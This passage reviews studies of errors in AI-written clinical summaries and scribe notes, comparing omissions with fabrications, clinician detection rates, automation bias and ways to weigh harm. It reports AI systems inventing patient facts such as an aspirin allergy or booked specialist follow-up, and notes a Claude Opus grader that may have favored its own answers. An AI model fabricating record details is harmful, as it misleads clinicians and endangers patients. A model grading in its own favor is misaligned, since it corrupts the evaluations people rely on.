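There were 64 omissions in all. GPT-4 most often left out abnormal findings from the physical exam, such as a heart murmur or a cut. It also left out scan results, symptoms and consultations with specialists. Some omissions could matter a great deal to the patient's next doctor. One summary didn't mention a concern about a Tylenol overdose, and another left out a previous blood clot in the lung.

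Many of the 48 fabrications were less alarming than they may seem. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the study, and in 15 cases GPT-4 made up something to fill the gap. In another 7, it added advice about when to return to the emergency department. The advice often suited the patient's condition, but it wasn't in the physician's note. When the researchers excluded made-up follow-up instructions and errors caused by the removed details, the share of summaries without errors rose from 33% to 47%.

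The 11 summaries with invented details of specialist follow-up are more worrying. A family doctor who reads that a patient will see a rheumatologist has no reason to make a referral, and the patient may wait for an appointment that nobody has booked.

Inaccuracies and fabrications were most common in the part of the summary about the plan. Asgari and colleagues likewise found major commission errors most often in the plan section, though it contained only 21% of them. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem. The next clinician looks to the plan for instructions, so a false statement there can lead directly to the wrong action.

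A model can omit many more facts when it summarizes a whole chart than when it summarizes a single note. In Kahl and colleagues' study, 10 physicians tried Epic's tool on recent patients' charts in August and September 2024. They commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by subject. Missing information came up 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. The physicians also made 20 complaints about confusing information and 71 positive remarks.

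The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together. Physicians complained about this limit 27 times. In one case it left room for only two notes. Newer models can take in far more text, which should remove most of these failures. A higher limit wouldn't necessarily have helped the patient whose summary omitted that doctors were assessing her for a kidney transplant, because that fact was in one of the notes the tool had summarized.

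These are counts of comments, so they can't be turned into error rates. Nobody checked every summary against its chart, and physicians could report a missing fact only if they knew it or went looking for it.

One of the five erroneous statements concerned a patient with a narrowed heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the cardiologist had described the narrowing as severe, but the summary described it as moderate. Kahl and colleagues report the reverse in their discussion. The discrepancy matters because understating the narrowing could delay an operation, while overstating it could lead to unnecessary treatment.

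### How much harm each error could do

In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors judged 44% of commission errors to be major, compared with 17% of omissions. In the San Francisco study, an emergency physician scored each GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). Fabrications had the lowest average score, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies.

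The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the average severity of an error depends on how many trivial errors the reviewers count. Asgari's reviewers went through every sentence of the transcripts and recorded 1,426 minor omissions, which made the typical omission look harmless. The San Francisco reviewers counted suitable but undocumented advice as fabrication, which similarly lowered the average severity of fabrications. The number of serious errors per summary avoids this problem, and by that measure omissions were the bigger danger in Asgari's data.

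Averages can also hide rare, serious errors. Only three of the San Francisco errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The worst was a fabrication that scored 6, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke when the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions that scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response to a suspected stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

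GPT-4 invented the stroke to fill a gap left by the removal of identifying details. That gap wouldn't exist in a hospital's own records, but those records have other gaps that a model might fill. Three errors are too few to show which kind of error is more likely to be catastrophic, especially since one physician assigned all the scores.

François Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford built MedAgentBrief, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the hospital course for a discharge summary. In a 10-week pilot that began in August 2025, 11 physicians received drafts for their patients every morning. They gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2.

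The physicians thought that 88 of the 100 summaries had no potential for harm if left unedited. They thought that 11 could cause mild harm, though 9 of these were unlikely to, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* gives 21 instead of 11, but this must be a mistake because the total would then be 110.

The summary with the moderate rating included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day course of treatment was already complete. The oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor who assumed they were the end of the treatment might have stopped them too early. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so even trained readers with the same text can disagree about severity.

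These figures probably make the tool look better than it is. Only 100 of the pilot's 384 discharges had feedback on their summaries. Physicians had used 88 of those 100 summaries, and they may have discarded some of the worst drafts without comment. The patients were also less severely ill than many hospital patients, and the researchers were testing their own tool. Still, inaccuracies were nearly as common as omissions.

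### Studies that found more false statements

Incorrect facts can be a bigger problem than omissions. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), 15 surgeons made 150 assessments of AI summaries, giving average scores of 3.79 out of 5 for completeness and 3.56 for correctness. They gave correctness one of the two lowest scores 35 times, and 26 of those involved apparent errors in dates.

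The newest and most detailed example comes from AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They collected most of the 565 notes in August 2026 and the rest in June. AI models searched each note for errors. Two models then tried to refute each suspected error that seemed important enough to check, and a third settled disagreements.

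Of 5,898 suspected errors, 618 remained after review, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Only 23% of these errors were omissions, while 29% were additions and 34% were wrong details. The rest were misplaced or unclassified text. Some errors were counted more than once because different searches found them, and Fox and colleagues estimate that about 265 were distinct.

Two of the scribes described physical examinations that couldn't have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In another case, a patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies. The answer was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the fabricated allergy could have led them to withhold an important treatment.

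The scribes had no access to a patient record, which may have led to some of the fabrications. They often made up a patient's name or sex when the conversation didn't make it clear. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of notes had an error. Omissions could also be serious. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient but kept the advice that followed from it.

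Earlier studies of scribes found a very different mix of errors, mostly omissions. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) compared five products and found errors in 26.3% of note elements, and 76.3% of those errors were omissions.

That comparison tested five scribe products on 14 simulated appointments, so the 26.3% figure doesn't measure how often a summary of a patient's chart will be wrong. Heymann (2026) describes it as a Mayo Clinic study of chart summaries. The Mayo Clinic label probably comes from the journal, *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*, which Praxis EMR's *Ambient AI in Medicine* names correctly.

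### Why the rates differ

| Study | Model and data | What the researchers counted | Omissions | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman and colleagues | Llama 2, records from 2023 | 150 assessments of 50 emergency handoff notes | 13 with the second-worst safety score | 11 with that score for faulty logic, none for fabrication |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023), mostly mock appointments | Sentences in 450 notes and their transcripts | 3.45% of transcript sentences; 0.64 major per note | 1.47% of note sentences; 0.19 major per note |
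| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023), visits from 2012 to 2023 | 100 emergency summaries | In 47% of summaries | Fabrications in 42%, inaccuracies in 10% |
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4 (March 2023), tested in 2024 | Comments on 147 chart summaries | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Stanford University | Gemini 2.5 Pro, patients from 2025 | Feedback on 100 hospital courses | In 25% of summaries | Inaccuracies in 20%, hallucinations in 2% |
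| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes, 2026 | 618 errors in 565 notes | 23% of errors; in 15% of notes | 63% of errors |

No two rows count quite the same thing, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Asgari's 3.45% is a share of sentences in a conversation, while the San Francisco study's 47% is a share of whole summaries. Despite the lower percentage, Asgari's notes averaged 3.8 omissions each, compared with 0.64 in the San Francisco summaries.

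Definitions also differ. The San Francisco study separates wrong details from invented ones, while Asgari and colleagues call both hallucinations. Researchers must also decide whether a fact in the wrong place counts as omitted. Fox and colleagues counted such facts as present, and a check of 40 rejected omissions suggested that 10 were rejected for this reason. A nurse who finds nothing under "Allergies" might consider the allergies omitted even if they appear elsewhere in the summary.

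The longer the record, the more a summary has to leave out. A summary of one emergency note has to drop roughly 70% of the words, but a summary of a long hospital stay has to drop nearly everything. Omissions are also harder to find in long records, because reviewers have to read the whole record to know what is missing. A low omission rate for a long stay could therefore reflect hurried checking.

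A better model doesn't necessarily reduce both errors equally. In the San Francisco study, 36% of GPT-3.5's summaries contained an inaccuracy, compared with 10% for the more capable GPT-4. The share with a fabrication fell from 64% to 42%, but the share with an omission barely changed, from 50% to 47%. GPT-4's summaries were also about a third shorter, so it may have chosen facts better but had less room for them. If so, a hospital that asks for very short summaries could lose part of the benefit of a better model.

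How suspected errors are reviewed can change the result more than any of this. Fox and colleagues took 1,295 of their suspected errors, from 115 notes, and had the same AI model review them under two different instructions. When they told it to reject an error if it reasonably could, it accepted 9.3%. When they asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction before the note entered the record, it accepted 79%. The share of notes with at least one accepted error was 28% under the first instruction and 97% under the second.

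Strict review rejects a larger share of suspected omissions than of suspected fabrications, because identifying omissions depends more on judgement. Fox and colleagues' reviewers accepted 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The San Francisco residents' initial agreement was also a little lower for omissions (91.9%) than for fabrications (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%).

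Differences in review explain only part of the gap in omissions between published studies, although Fox and colleagues argue that they could produce gaps that large. When the reviewer or instructions changed, the omission share for the same suspected errors ranged from 22% to 34%, well below the 54% to 86% in earlier studies of scribes and AI-written notes. The studies also covered different products, and human reviewers may have looked for different errors in the first place.

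Their strict count probably leaves out many real errors. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them genuine. The clinicians also agreed with nearly all the errors that the AI reviewers had accepted, so they may have tended to accept any suspected error as real. Fox's contact address is at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and so benefits if hospitals worry about errors. The researchers have published their prompts and results, so others can repeat the count using their own standard.

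NHS England tells organizations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. A hospital comparing products also needs to know which facts each supplier counted and what instructions its reviewers received, because a product with a reported rate of 5% could be worse than one with a rate of 30% if the two were measured differently.

### How clinicians' own notes compare

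An AI summary usually replaces or speeds up a clinician's writing, so its errors are best judged against the clinician's. In Hartman's study, physicians' handoffs were more complete and safer than the AI's. In Asgari and colleagues' study, notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts had fewer omissions than the AI notes but slightly more commission errors.

By contrast, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* found that AI-written hospital courses were at least as complete as physicians' but contained more confabulations (fabrications). *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) also found more errors in AI discharge narratives than in physicians', though the average error was about equally harmful.

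Physicians' notes aren't a perfect standard. Fox and colleagues describe a scribe company's study in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same appointments. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been things they saw but nobody said aloud. Fox's own study had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether the scribes made notes better or worse.

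### Newer models and clinical advice

Tests of AI summaries lag behind the models that hospitals can buy. The most recent notes in these studies are Fox's, from August 2026, and the researchers couldn't find out which version of each product wrote them. In September 2026, OpenAI released a tool that answers questions about a patient's chart in Epic. Physicians rated 99.1% of 4,363 responses as safe, but Heymann points out that OpenAI published no method. A "safe" rating also doesn't show whether a response left anything out, unless the physicians checked the chart.

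Researchers have tested newer models more thoroughly on clinical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variations. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The latest version, with tests from May and June 2026, covers 20 language models and four AI tools made for clinicians.

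The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which here means the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

This task differs from summarizing a record, which only requires selecting and restating facts that are already there. To avoid an omission in this task, the system has to work out what should happen next, and the answer may not be in the text it receives. A model that is poor at suggesting a missing test could still be good at reporting one that a doctor has ordered.

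The scoring may also exaggerate the share of omissions. An AI grader compared each response with the specialists' list, and Wu and colleagues found that it often counted an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor answering a colleague's question might leave to that colleague. Still, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

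The method does solve one problem with the summary studies, which is that researchers who look for omissions after reading a summary can be influenced by what it includes. The specialists instead decided which actions mattered before the grader scored any response. An omission counted as severe only if all three specialists who rated that action gave it the highest severity.

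## Do clinicians notice what an AI draft leaves out?

The error rates so far are for drafts that no clinician had reviewed. Most hospitals rely on a clinician to read and correct the draft, so the next team receives whatever errors that clinician missed. The drafts in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major commission errors per note. A reviewer who caught nine in ten of both would leave 0.06 omissions and 0.02 commission errors per note, while one who caught a third would leave 0.43 and 0.13. In experiments, clinicians have usually caught between a quarter and a half of errors.

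### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose the summary for the man with pneumonia says that his doctors paused apixaban on Monday. A reviewer can check this by searching the record for the drug and reading the entry. Each additional sentence in the summary adds more to check, and a link from each sentence to its source makes every search quicker.

Noticing that the summary doesn't mention apixaban takes more work than checking a fact it does mention. The reviewer has to read the record, decide which facts the next clinician needs, and then look for them in the summary. In Asgari's study, that would mean considering about 110 sentences of transcript, compared with looking up 29 sentences of the note. The difference is much larger after a long hospital stay. Links from the summary to the record don't help, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from.

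The reviewer also needs the whole summary, since a fact that seems missing could be under an unexpected heading. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a physician on the research team reviewed ten suspected omissions but saw only an excerpt of the note for eight of them. The physician declined to judge two of those eight, commenting on one that they would need to see more of the note.

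For reasons like these, researchers often assume that omissions are harder to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), for instance, cites this difficulty as a reason to judge AI notes mainly by how much of the important content they include.

But the argument holds only if reviewers check the summary against the record. If they read the summary alone, they will notice a false statement only when it looks wrong. "A repeat chest X-ray on Wednesday showed that the lung had cleared" looks normal, so a reviewer who never opens the record could miss that fabrication as easily as the omission of apixaban.

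### Planted errors in messages to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested what physicians catch by planting errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation and could edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

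- a misspelled medication name;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which acids build up in the blood.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one of the 20 fixed all four. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to fix each error. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis.

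Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between 25% and 33% of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. The researchers take this as a sign that people miss omissions, but no more often than they miss other errors. They call the comparison only indicative, because the task differed from checking a clinical note.

This is weak evidence against the common assumption. If the two unrecognized emergencies were the omissions and the other two drafts contained the objective errors, the physicians had 40 chances to catch each type. A true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample that small. The result also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, since a different misspelling might have been much easier to spot.

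The omissions also differed from those in a handoff summary. The drafts failed to tell patients they needed urgent care, and the warning signs were in the patient's own message. A physician had to recognize the illness but didn't have to search hundreds of pages for a missing fact. So even if omissions are no harder to catch in a short message, they could be much harder to catch in the summary of a long hospital stay.

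The study also did not test the most deceptive kind of fabrication, an invented but plausible fact about a patient. Physicians could catch the misspelled drug or the outdated vaccine advice from general knowledge, but even more of them might have missed a made-up patient detail.

Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without editing it. At least 13 failed to fix each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would wrongly assume those physicians had caught the error.

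### Errors in cancer records

Specialists did somewhat better in a study by May and colleagues (2026), who inserted errors into simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients. Oncology specialists detected 47.8% of the errors on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini-high detected 87.8%, but Gemma 3 27B, which hospitals can run on their own computers, detected only 35.6%.

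Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) gives these figures for all errors combined, with no separate rate for omissions. Its examples are incorrect chemotherapy regimens and conflicting laboratory values, which a specialist can often spot without consulting another document. A missing drug may not conflict with anything, so the 47.8% is better evidence about false statements than about omissions.

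The closest figure for omissions comes from *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Three clinicians, asked to look for missing content without assistance, found 50.4% of the omissions and spent 11.4 minutes on each review. Few clinicians have that long for each summary, and nobody normally tells them what kind of error to expect.

### Three minutes to edit a hospital course

William Small and colleagues at NYU Langone gave clinicians much less time. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* covered 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Epic's tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote a hospital course for each patient, and the researchers compared it with the one the patient's own clinicians had written.

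Ten resident physicians edited both versions without being told which was which. They had 10 minutes to review each patient's record, then three minutes to improve each hospital course. The AI drafts averaged 282 words, so reading one would take more than a minute.

| | AI drafts | Physicians' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning, on an automatic measure | 2.4% | 4.9% |
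| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Average length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |

Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better, but the residents may instead have noticed fewer of the drafts' problems. Residents added little text to the AI drafts, which could mean that little was missing or that they didn't see what was missing. They removed about twice as much as they added, and hurried cuts can create omissions that weren't in the draft.

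Eight hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital care) then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations. They rated the AI versions more complete by an average of 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and found no significant difference in conciseness or cohesion. But the AI versions scored about 1 point worse on avoiding confabulations. On this measure, the hospitalists preferred the physicians' version in 52 evaluations, though only slightly in 43 of them, preferred the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129.

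These ratings show that false statements remained after residents edited the drafts, but nobody counted errors both before and after editing, so we don't know how many the residents caught. The hospitalists attributed many of the remaining false statements to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. GPT-4 couldn't process the whole record at once, so the tool had to work from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models should reduce this problem.

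The completeness ratings are also only indirect evidence about dangerous omissions. The AI versions scored well because they more consistently covered the reason for admission, the treatment, and the patient's condition at discharge. A hospital course could cover all of that and still leave out the plan to restart apixaban. The hospitalists had only 10 minutes with each record, so they might not have noticed the omission.

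After the study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker’s Hospital Review. The links should help with the errors that the hospitalists found more often in the AI versions. But they won't reveal a fact that the summary omits, and a summary full of working links may even look more complete than it is.

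### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Researchers first studied it in fields such as aviation, long before language models. Small told Becker's Hospital Review that it is a particular risk for busy people, who can copy and paste a draft without thinking about the consequences of an error.

Clinicians may assume that a patient doesn't have a problem if an AI summary doesn't mention it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar error among participants who prescribed drugs with software that gave safety alerts. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was right and rose by 86.6% when it was wrong. Participants missed 28.7% more errors when the software failed to give an alert than when they had no software, apparently because they took the lack of an alert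 as a sign that the prescription was safe.

The words "omission" and "commission" have different meanings in this literature, where they describe a person's errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine didn't detect it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow the machine's advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the terms in much the same way.

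Under the two meanings, a summary's error and the doctor's error can have opposite labels. If a summary includes a fabricated X-ray result, the hospital's checking software doesn't flag it, and a doctor signs the summary, then the summary contains a commission error but the doctor has made an omission error. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and a doctor follows the computer's suggestion to prescribe penicillin, the summary contains an omission error and the doctor has made a commission error.

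The prescribing experiment found 13.5% more omission errors than commission errors, though the difference was significant in only one of the three conditions. The participants weren't checking summaries, so the result doesn't prove that clinicians overlook missing facts more often than false ones when they do.

Reviewers are least likely to catch a computer's errors when the system is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. A nurse checking an AI shift report after 12 hours on the ward may face all three. The researchers in Biro's study suggested that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

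A better model could make people review its drafts less carefully. In an extreme case, if the model made half as many errors but reviewers went from catching half of all errors to catching none, just as many would reach the next clinician as before.

### Authors and receivers

A clinician who has been caring for the patient can spot omissions more easily. A doctor who paused the man's apixaban on Monday may remember doing so and notice that the summary omits it, without reopening the record.

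Clinicians who know the patients do report missing facts, as physicians did in the San Diego and Stanford studies. But nobody knows how many omissions they overlooked, so their reports don't show what share they caught. The pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* has the same problem. In it, 31 physicians used an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the 7,545 notes for errors, including omissions. A physician who had forgotten part of the visit might well have rated an incomplete note as complete.

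Clinicians who know a patient's case can also miss a gap in the draft because they fill it in from memory. The outgoing interns in Chang and colleagues' study thought they had communicated far more than they had. Similarly, an author who knows about the apixaban may read "irregular heartbeat, continue usual treatment" as including it, when the next doctor doesn't know what the usual treatment is. The person who signs a discharge summary may also know only about the end of the stay. For example, a doctor who took over on Thursday and sends the man home on Friday wasn't there when the team paused the drug.

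The clinician receiving the handoff usually has no memory of the patient. They can still question a statement that looks odd, look it up, or ask the patient, who may mention a blood thinner that the summary left out. But to search systematically for omissions, they would have to read the record, which is the work the summary is supposed to save them.

Small's residents were also editing summaries for patients they had never treated. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, that this unfamiliarity and the 10-minute limit may have kept the residents from detecting subtle errors. The patients' own doctors might have done better, particularly with omissions, but none of these experiments compared the two groups.

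Who reads the draft first could therefore matter as much as how carefully they read it. Duke's intensive care tool sends its summaries to the incoming physician. Unless the outgoing physician also checks them, the only reviewer is the physician less likely to know that something is missing.

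## How should an omitted fact be weighed against a fabricated one?

A hospital comparing two AI summary tools may find that one omits more facts and the other produces more false statements. To choose between them, it has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one false statement. Researchers seldom make that comparison. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of AI clinical summaries. Half of them analyzed errors, but only one explicitly assessed the risk to patients.

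Asgari and colleagues tested prompts on 25 consultations, and choosing between two of them means weighing omissions against commission errors. With the first prompt, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary note and made 10 major omissions and 1 major commission error. With the second, it filled in a fixed set of fields and made no major omissions but 2 major commission errors. These counts are too small to show which prompt is better in general, but they are useful for testing rules for weighing the two kinds of error.

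### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is to count all errors equally. By that rule the second prompt is much better, with 2 major errors against 11. The rule requires no estimates of harm, but its results depend on how many trivial errors the reviewers record. Across all 450 notes in Asgari's study, omissions outnumber commission errors by nine to one when every error is counted, but by only 3.4 to one when the count is limited to major errors.

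It can also be unclear what counts as one error. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues used to test AI scribes, a patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. The note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. A reviewer could count this as one wrong detail or as two errors, an omission and a fabrication.

A stricter rule is to reject any summary that contains a fabrication, since a medical record shouldn't describe events that never happened. A checker can apply this rule without deciding which facts the summary should contain. But the rule would probably favor Asgari's first prompt, despite its 10 major omissions.

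If the rule covered all false statements, many notes written by people would also fail. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per clinician-written note. A hospital could instead reject only summaries with dangerous fabrications, such as an invented aspirin allergy. That is a sensible minimum standard, but there seems to be little reason to accept a summary that omits a penicillin allergy.

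Some researchers give each kind of error a fixed weight. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests how well AI systems check proposed cancer treatments, bases 30% of its safety score on not approving unsupported therapies and 20% on flagging cases that lack critical information. It weights false approvals more heavily because they endorse a treatment that could harm the patient. That may be right for cancer treatments, but a fixed weight for omissions in handoff summaries would penalize leaving out a minor cut as much as leaving out a "do not resuscitate" order.

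The third rule is to weigh each error by its expected harm. This rule takes more work to apply than the others, but it can account for both the finger and the resuscitation order.

### Calculating expected harm

For each kind of error:

**expected harm = frequency × severity × chance that nobody catches it**

- Frequency is the average number of these errors per summary.
- Severity is the average harm one of them would do if nobody corrected it.
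- The last factor is the probability that the error affects care before anyone notices it. If readers catch 30% of errors in time, it is 0.7.

Asgari's 450 notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major commission errors. Assuming readers catch the same share of each, commission errors would do more total harm only if an uncaught major commission error did more than about 3.4 times (286 ÷ 84) as much harm as an uncaught major omission. If it did twice as much harm, for example, omissions would still be the bigger problem overall.

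This break-even ratio changes if readers catch more of one kind of error than the other:

**break-even ratio = (omissions ÷ commission errors) × (share of omissions uncaught ÷ share of commission errors uncaught)**

Suppose readers catch half of the commission errors but only a quarter of the omissions. The ratio becomes 3.4 × (0.75 ÷ 0.5), or about 5.1. If each commission error did five times as much harm as an omission, the two kinds of error would then do almost equal total harm. If the detection rates were swapped, the ratio would be about 2.3. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured both for clinicians reading handoff summaries.

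The ratio of 3.4 is also specific to GPT-4 in 2023, Asgari's prompts and mostly mock appointments. In Stanford's 2025 pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians' feedback gives a ratio of only about 1.1 (25 to 22). However, that ratio includes minor errors and counts affected summaries rather than individual errors.

Multiplying average severity by the average chance of going uncaught can mislead when severe errors are easier or harder to catch than mild ones. For example, two errors might be equally common, but one does 1 unit of harm if uncaught and goes uncaught 90% of the time, while the other does 10 units and goes uncaught 10% of the time. Multiplying their average severity of 5.5 units by the average chance of 50% gives 2.75 units of harm per error. The correct figure is 0.95, because the first error does 0.9 units of harm on average and the second does 1.0. Calculating the harm of each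 error separately and then adding up the results is safer.

### Putting a number on severity

Severity is the hardest factor to estimate. Researchers rarely track how an error in a summary affected patients, so they ask clinicians or models to predict the consequences. Asgari and colleagues graded harm on five levels, from a minor injury with quick recovery to the death or permanent incapacity of several patients. A scale like this ranks errors but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another.

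In their test of clinical advice, Wu and colleagues gave a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24, whether the system recommended something harmful or failed to recommend something the patient needed. They chose these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of the models. That makes the ranking dependable, but it doesn't show that a severe error does three times as much harm as a moderate one.

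Another option is to report the two kinds of harm separately. *IatroBench* (2026), which also tests clinical advice, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus an average of 0.79 for harm from omissions and 0.16 for harm from commissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 and 0.09. GPT-5.2 has the lower combined score only if a point of commission harm counts for at least about five times as much as a point of omission harm. The scores came from a Claude Opus model, which could have favored its own answers, but they still show how a single combined score can hide a choice of weights.

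Severity grades can also change with the grader. In their companion paper on AI judges, Fox and colleagues asked two successive generations of one AI model to grade the same 171 test omissions without a written standard. Agreement between the two was not much better than chance (kappa 0.18). Of the 52 omissions that one model put in the middle category, "supporting", the other graded 37 as critical.

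A written standard helps graders agree. When a physician used Fox and colleagues' rubric to grade 20 omitted facts, 70% of the grades matched the existing ones and none differed by more than one level. But one level can matter a great deal, since raising an error from mild to moderate on Wu's scale multiplies its weight by eight, which is more than the 3.4 to 1 ratio in frequency between Asgari's major omissions and commission errors.

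### Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis

Engineers have combined frequency, severity and detection to rank failures for decades. In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a team maps a process, lists the ways each step can fail (the "failure modes") and works out the effects. The team then scores each failure to deal with the most important ones first. The aerospace and car industries have used the closely related failure mode and effects analysis widely, and health care adopted it in the early 1990s.

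The scores usually run from 1 to 10 for how often the failure occurs, how severe its effects are, and how hard it is to detect. *Risk Management in Magnetic Resonance*, a typical hospital example, multiplies the three scores to give each failure a priority from 1 to 1,000. A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure, so this score corresponds to the last factor in the expected-harm formula.

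*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMECA to AI summaries. A panel of eight experts from different disciplines listed 14 failure modes and defined five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then applied the list and scales to 36 discharge summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

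The reviewers worked independently in two rounds, and their agreement improved in the second. Agreement about which failures were present became moderate to substantial, and agreement about their severity and detectability became good. The reviewers rated the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on average.

This suggests that trained reviewers can use the scales consistently, at least on a small set of patients. There were nine summaries per patient on average, so the reviewers may have come to know the records well and found omissions more easily than they would on a busy ward. Reviewers can also agree on a detectability score that is wrong. After finding an omission, they have to guess whether someone else would miss it, and it may look more obvious to them than to a doctor who hadn't been searching. Measuring how many planted errors clinicians catch would provide better evidence of detectability.

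FMECA has a well-known mathematical problem. Its scores are ordinal, which means that they give an order without fixing the distance between levels. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out the consequences:

- A failure with a severity of 3 and a probability of 8 gets the same priority as one with a severity of 8 and a probability of 3. If both have a detection score of 8, both get 192, even though one might cause a small bruise and the other a major injury.
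- Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first failure's priority but only 24 to the second's.
- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur at all, so a gap between two priorities is hard to interpret.

The same thing can happen on five-point scales. Suppose an omission scores 4 for occurrence, 2 for severity and 5 for detection, while a fabrication scores 2, 5 and 3. Multiplying the scores gives the omission the higher priority, at 40 against 30. But if a severity of 2 means an extra blood test and a 5 means death, few clinicians would agree with that order.

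People still multiply the scores, as in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*. The expected-harm formula partly avoids the problem, because errors per summary and the percentage uncaught are real quantities that can be multiplied. Evaluators still have to assign severity a number, so they should state their weights and try others to see whether the conclusion changes.

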